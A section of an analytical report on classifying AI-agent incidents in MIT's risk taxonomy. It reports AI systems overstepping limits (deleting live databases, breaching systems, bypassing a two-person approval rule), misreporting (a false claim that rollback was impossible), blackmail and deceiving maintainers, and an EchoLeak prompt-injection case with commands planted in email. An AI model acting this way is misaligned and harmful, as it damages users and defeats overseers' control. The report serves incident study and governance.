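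Even so, a subdomain for harm from single agents would be a mistake. The MIT team had a reason to give interaction between agents its own subdomain, since it can produce dangers that none of the agents would pose alone. Acting alone doesn't create a distinct kind of danger in this way. The new subdomain would be a catch-all for cases such as a hijacked assistant, a careless coding agent and a blackmailing agent, which have little in common except that each can act, and which need different remedies. Because each case gets only one domain code, a coder who used the new subdomain for EchoLeak could no longer record that an outsider had exploited a security weakness.

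## The cases compared and the proposed repairs

The attack on Hugging Face fits four subdomains but can have only one code, and most of the other agent harms have a similar problem. The table shows this report's own coding of each case, using the functional reading of intent. The published coding of the Replit deletion is the same.

| Case | Entity | Intent | Timing | Subdomain | Strongest rival | What the code leaves out |
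|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | The agent's access to live data, and the backup |
| Gemini CLI deletion | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | None close | The missing check after each command |
| EchoLeak | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment | 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 2.1 Compromise of privacy | That the agent worked against its own user |
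| GTG-1002 espionage | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | How much of the work the agent did |
| Blackmail experiment | AI | Intentional | Post-deployment | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | The threat to a person |
| Pressure on GitHub maintainers | AI | Intentional | Other | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | The deception of people outside the test |
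| Three Anthropic breaches | AI | Intentional | Other for two, Pre-deployment for the internal model | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | The intrusion that outsiders suffered, and the open connection |
| January breach by an early Opus 4.6 | AI | Other | Pre-deployment | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | That the model had tried to stop |
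| Hugging Face attack | AI | Intentional | Other | 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | The victim's loss, and each agent's readiness to cheat |

The intent code for the January breach is Other because it isn't clear what the model was trying to do after its attempts to abandon the exercise failed.

### Three kinds of difficulty

Sometimes two categories fit the same event because each covers part of it. EchoLeak was an attack on an AI system (2.2) and also a leak of confidential data (2.1). The Hugging Face attack depended on cooperation between agents (7.6) and on their willingness to cheat (7.1). A coder can defend either category, but a reader who searches under the one the coder didn't choose will miss the case.

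In other cases, a single category is broad enough to cover events that needed different safeguards. Subdomain 7.3 covers both deletions and the January breach, although the first deletion needed an enforceable freeze, the second a check after each command, and the breach a working way to end the exercise. Coders would probably agree on 7.3 for all three, but readers would learn little from that code.

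A category can also cover the harm but be written for human culprits, as 4.3 is for blackmail and 4.2 for cyberattacks. The blackmail scenario, the pressure on the maintainers, the three Anthropic breaches and the Hugging Face attack therefore all have codes from domain 7, so someone who looks for extortion or intrusions under domain 4 won't find them.

The espionage campaign fits its subdomain well, and EchoLeak fits 2.2 fairly well, although 2.1 is also plausible. These are the only two of the nine rows in which a person wanted the harm, and each of the other seven shows at least one of the difficulties. The rows are not a sample of agent incidents, so they can't show how common the difficulties are. But they suggest that the taxonomy works best when someone uses an agent to cause harm or attacks the agent itself.

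### Causes and harms in one list

The difficulties all arise because the Domain Taxonomy puts causes and harms in the same list. Subdomain 2.1 is defined by a harm, the exposure of private information, regardless of how it happens. Subdomains 7.1 and 7.3 are defined by causes; 7.3, for example, covers unreliable systems, whatever damage follows. Subdomain 4.3 combines a harm, such as fraud or blackmail, with a cause, a person who uses AI to commit it.

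If an unreliable agent leaks a customer's medical records, 7.3 describes the cause and 2.1 the harm, but the coder can record only one. Separate columns for cause and harm would let the coder record both more efficiently than a longer list would. With four causes and five harms, two columns need nine labels to cover all 20 combinations, whereas a single list needs 20.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes taxonomies of why an incident occurred from taxonomies of the harm it caused, and puts MIT's Domain Taxonomy in the second group. That is right for subdomain 2.1 and most of the discrimination domain, but not for domain 7, which holds about a quarter of the repository's records.

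The Causal Taxonomy doesn't capture the information that the Domain Taxonomy leaves out, because it records who caused a risk, with what intent and when, but not what went wrong. The Replit and Gemini deletions have the same codes on all three axes.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say their scheme does not separate "instrumental risks" from "terminal risks", or record the type of harm or the type of AI system. Their examples of system types, reinforcement learning and large language models, are kinds of technology. A field based on those examples would still not separate an agent from a chatbot, since both can run on the same model.

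Causes and harms are mixed in one list because some frameworks describe unreliable AI without a resulting harm, and others describe lost privacy without a cause. A coder who must follow the literal wording can place both kinds of statement in a single list, while requiring separate columns for cause and harm would leave many cells empty. Incident reports usually include both a cause and a harm, so mixing the two is a bigger drawback when classifying incidents.

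### Several subdomains for one event

The simplest repair is to let a coder choose more than one subdomain. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents taken from news reports, already gives each incident one or more of MIT's domain tags. But it allows only one causal tag per incident, chosen from eight combinations of two entities, two intents and two times. It omits MIT's "Other" level, so its causal coding is less flexible than MIT's. A coder could tag an incident like EchoLeak as both a security attack and a privacy breach, but would have to name either the attacker or Copilot as the cause.

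An incident registry can give an event several codes and still count it only once in its totals. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related events and matches them with a list of ten agent risks from OWASP, the software-security organisation. The 451 records within the list's scope have 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 of those records have more than one. Each record lists its dominant code first, so users can count events by the first code alone and search for cases by all of them.

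Under this rule, the Hugging Face attack would keep 7.6 as its first code and add 7.1 and 4.2. A researcher studying misaligned behaviour would then find it, and so would a security team looking for intrusions.

However, to add 4.2, the coder has to overlook the words "using AI systems", because no person used the agents to attack Hugging Face. Allowing several codes means the coder doesn't have to choose between categories, but the definition still requires a human culprit. MIT would also have to reword domain 4 so that 4.2 and 4.3 cover harm done by an AI system as well as harm done with its help, and use only the Entity axis to record who or what caused the harm. This rewording is this report's own suggestion.

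Widening the definitions would be a smaller change than it seems. According to the preprint's tables, the entity is already an AI system in 15% of the records in 4.2 and 6% of those in 4.3, so the coders have not required a human culprit. If the wider definitions applied only to additional codes, no first code would have to change. The blackmail scenario would stay in 7.1 and also be coded 4.3, so a charity that filters for extortion would find it.

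Assigning several codes to the Replit deletion doesn't improve its classification. The deletion could also be coded 5.1 for the user's reliance on a chat instruction and 3.1 for the false statement about rollback, but its main code would still be 7.3, and a reader still wouldn't know what the agent could access.

### Who instructed, who acted and who was harmed

A second repair replaces the single entity with separate entries for who gave the instruction, who carried it out and who suffered. In EchoLeak, an outside attacker gave the instruction to find confidential data, Copilot carried it out, and the employee's organisation suffered the loss. In the espionage campaign, the group gave the instructions, Claude Code carried out most of them, and other organisations suffered. The two cases currently have the same causal codes. If the record also named the agent's rightful user, separate entries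 would show that the EchoLeak attacker had taken over somebody else's agent.

A record of the Replit deletion would name Jason Lemkin twice, as the person who gave the instructions and as the person harmed. A researcher could find agents that hurt their own users by searching for records that name the same person in both roles. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which the victims were customers who had never dealt with the agent. In 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

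Separate entries would also help with intent, because the coder could record each party's intent separately. In the debt-collection example, the collector didn't expect the threat, but the agent made it to get the money. The coder could enter Unintentional for the collector and Intentional for the agent. Readers who think only people can intend things would use the first entry, while those who accept the functional reading would use both. The coder would no longer have to decide whether an agent can have intentions.

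Kumar and colleagues have taken a step in this direction with a registry that includes a field for causal role. It has four options: the agent acted, the AI system was the target, a person acted on its output, or the source only elicited a response. The agent acted in 380 of the 487 records. Coders can choose only one option, though, even for a hijacked assistant, which is both a target and an actor. The curators marked 113 records, or 23%, as debatable. Asking about each party separately would probably remove some of these doubts, because a coder could record both the hijacking and the action without choosing between them.

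The Hugging Face attack would be hard to classify under the scheme. OpenAI gave each agent its task, but some agents then assigned tasks to others, so the entry for who gave the instructions would have to allow an AI system. Because hundreds of agents both gave and received instructions, the entry would be accurate but not very informative.

### Autonomy, permissions and reversibility

When a case is placed in subdomain 7.3, the classification doesn't record how freely the agent could act, what it could access, or whether anyone could undo the damage. Several research groups have proposed recording such facts.

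*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation accident investigation. It describes three kinds of factor. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and the term does not imply a human-like mind.

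Under this method, EchoLeak has several causes. The software around Copilot's model failed to filter the malicious email and the harmful output, which is a system factor. The attacker's message in the inbox is a contextual factor. The cognitive error is uncertain, because Copilot may have failed to tell the planted commands from its user's request, or may have recognised them and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need logs and records of the model's reasoning to find out which. MIT code 2.2 can be assigned without answering that question, but it doesn't record that the question is open.

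They also recommend that incident reports describe each tool the agent used, the actions the tool allowed, the data or services it gave access to, and any login it required. These details would have helped in the Kiro case, where the agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes. By this report's reading, the Kiro outage and the Replit deletion would both have the codes AI, Unintentional, Post-deployment and 7.3. A permissions field would distinguish an agent that inherited a senior engineer's rights from one that worked in a project where test and live data were not separated.

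Wang and colleagues give a further reason to record the arrangement as well as the model. They studied 695 incidents from two public databases and identified 12 ways in which the interaction between people and agents fails. All 12 occurred both when users were involved at each step and when the agent took the lead, but the form of the failure differed, including how far the harm spread and whether anyone could reverse it. They conclude that the same model can fail differently at the same task, depending on how much it does before a person is next involved.

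The table applies five possible fields to the Replit deletion. The labels for autonomy and realised harm come from Kumar and colleagues, and the rest are this report's own.

| Field | Replit deletion | How far public records cover the field |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Semi-autonomous: the agent acted without approval of each command, within a task the user had given it | Kumar and colleagues label all 336 records in which a generative system acted; Wang and colleagues use only two bands |
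| Permissions | The agent could change the live database | Kumar and colleagues have no information on tool access for any of their 487 records |
| Reversibility | Reversible through rollback | Too patchy for Kumar and colleagues to analyse |
| Realised harm | Yes | Kumar and colleagues report a value for every record |
| Type of harm | Damage to property, and lost time | The Incident Tracker rates 13 categories of harm |

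The field for realised harm is simple, and it is useful because MIT's codes are the same for a demonstration and a theft. Kumar and colleagues record EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability because no customer is known to have suffered. The distinction matters for any count, since only five of the 285 records from responsible disclosures and research demonstrations involved realised harm.

The field for whether a real party suffered a loss should appear alongside the one for reversibility, because readers might otherwise assume the loss was permanent. Kumar and colleagues describe the Replit case as "real data loss", but Lemkin recovered the data.

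The Incident Tracker's separate harm ratings already provide part of this repair. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes scores from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). An older page lists ten types of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and violations of human rights, and a newer one lists 13. The scale builds on *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that users can customise for their own data.

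The repository has no such ratings, and the Tracker's ratings don't show what an agent could reach. According to Kumar and colleagues, CSET's taxonomy also includes a judgement of autonomy, but it is an optional part of the AI Incident Database.

A new field can also mislead readers when its categories draw on different sources. In the registry, the share of records with realised harm is 8% for both assistants and agents that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. This rise does not by itself show that autonomy makes agents more dangerous. The records for less autonomous systems come mostly from researchers who demonstrated a weakness without hurting anyone, while more than half of those for fully autonomous systems come from attacks and failures in actual use. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of sources,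 the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise as autonomy increases. The researchers warn that even these adjusted figures rest on very few records for agents that need approval.

### A category or a tag for agents

A new subdomain for harm by single agents would be a catch-all, and any case moved into it would lose its current code. The agent that pressured the GitHub maintainers would share a category with the Replit agent, and its classification would still not show that it deceived the maintainers.

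Autonomy is also a matter of degree. Wang and colleagues decline to treat "agent" as a yes-or-no category, and coders would find the boundary awkward to apply. Copilot in EchoLeak is a borderline case, and the security weakness would keep or lose its code depending on whether the coder counted Copilot as an agent.

Such a category would also become less useful over time. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy based on the technology of an earlier period would now put most incidents under "other". A subdomain for agents could instead become too broad to be informative, covering much of the database if most software becomes able to act through tools.

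A tag is a better way to make agents searchable because it does not change the subdomain. Wang and colleagues report that the databases they used already tag some incidents as "agentic". The tag was not enough, so they also searched for 98 agent products by name and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They checked a random sample of 280 incidents that these searches had not found, and 23 qualified. If the sample is representative, the study included 695 incidents and missed about 230 eligible ones. A coder would therefore need to read each report, rather than rely on its title, to apply an agent tag.

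### The case for leaving the scheme alone

The best argument against repair is that a widely shared coarse scheme can be more useful than a precise one that few people use. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a common coding scheme to compare the risks that developers describe in their models' documentation, the risks in MIT's repository, and the harms reported in the AI Incident Database. It could use the labels that MIT's coders had already assigned to the repository's risks. Every change to the categories makes such comparisons harder, because someone must recode the old records or explain why the totals have changed.

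Finer categories can also lower agreement between coders, because two people who choose the same domain may choose different subdomains. If two coders put the same 100 incidents in 7.3, they agree on all of them. If MIT then splits 7.3 into four by mechanism, and the coders disagree about the mechanism in 30 incidents, their agreement falls to 70%, even though neither has changed their mind about the original coding.

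The evidence on this point is indirect. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared a language model's choices with human labels for 300 harms reported in the news, using only MIT's seven domains. The model scored 0.90 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or mark them as out of scope, and the three could not converge on some incidents. The two studies used different categories and material, so the comparison doesn't prove that the number of categories caused the difference in results.

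A small number of options doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people judged whether incidents fully matched a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles. Their average agreement was 0.56, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Because there were so few raters, the study calls this comparison a sanity check. Wang and colleagues reached 0.85 on a similar scale when two of them used three written grounds for exclusion to decide which of 50 incidents to include. Clear rules probably matter as much as the number of categories.

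This objection is a strong one against splitting 7.3 but a much weaker one against adding fields, because two coders who disagree about an agent's permissions can still agree on its subdomain. Sidhu and colleagues make the related point that several taxonomies can be useful together because they help answer different questions. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three, which cover harms, technical causes and MIT's categories.

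The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy of technical causes also accounts for uncertainty by having coders mark each cause as "known" or "potential". For the Replit deletion, we would mark the missing separation between databases as known and a missing skill in the model as potential. This would keep the useful detail within 7.3 without presenting a guess as a fact.

A more serious objection to new fields is that the evidence needed to fill them is often missing. Wang and colleagues used just two bands of autonomy because incident reports rarely describe approval rules, background activity or the range of actions open to an agent. The registry's field for tool access is empty in all 487 records, and a field for permissions could end up the same way. Kumar and colleagues also found no information in 390 records about whether safeguards had worked. They disclose a conflict of interest, since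 their employer sells security products for agents, but that gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate the gaps in their own data.

Some of the evidence may no longer exist when investigators ask for it. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. If an incident came to light after three months, the records could already be gone. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing. Longer storage would help investigators, but a leak could then expose more private conversations.

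Finally, Slattery and colleagues expect users to adapt the taxonomies, and companies have done so. The MIT AI Risk Initiative quotes Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, as saying the repository gave it a starting point for its own risk taxonomy. A bank that uses payment agents could likewise add a column for spending limits to its own copy. But if every organisation adds different columns, their records will again be hard to compare, which is the problem the repository was meant to reduce.

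### The repairs that survive

Of the proposed repairs, recording additional subdomains holds up best against these objections. If the most relevant subdomain is still listed first, the existing totals remain valid and users gain another way to find a case. Coders may disagree about the additional codes, but that would not affect the first. The repair suits both the repository and the Incident Tracker, because a sentence from a framework can fit two subdomains without any added detail. Rewording domain 4 to include AI systems as culprits is also worthwhile if it affects only the additional codes.

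Separate entries for who instructed, who acted and who was harmed would also work, but only for incidents. News reports usually name these parties, even when they omit permissions. A risk record often consists of a sentence such as "the model generates harmful content", which names neither an instructor nor a victim. Coders working on the repository would have to leave most of these entries blank or would be tempted to guess, which would break the rule of literal wording.

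Among the added fields, realised harm and a rough scale of autonomy are ready to use now, provided that nobody reads the autonomy scale as a measure of danger. Permissions and reversibility are the most useful fields for preventing another incident like the Replit deletion, but they are also the hardest to fill in from press reports. Having a language model infer them for 1,600 old incidents would make little sense. They belong on the forms that companies and users fill in to report new incidents, with "unknown" as a permitted answer.

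Neither a new subdomain for agents nor a division of subdomain 7.3 into finer ones is justified, because both would change categories that other researchers already use. Without changing those categories, a tag can make agents searchable, and the "known" and "potential" markers can record why a system failed.
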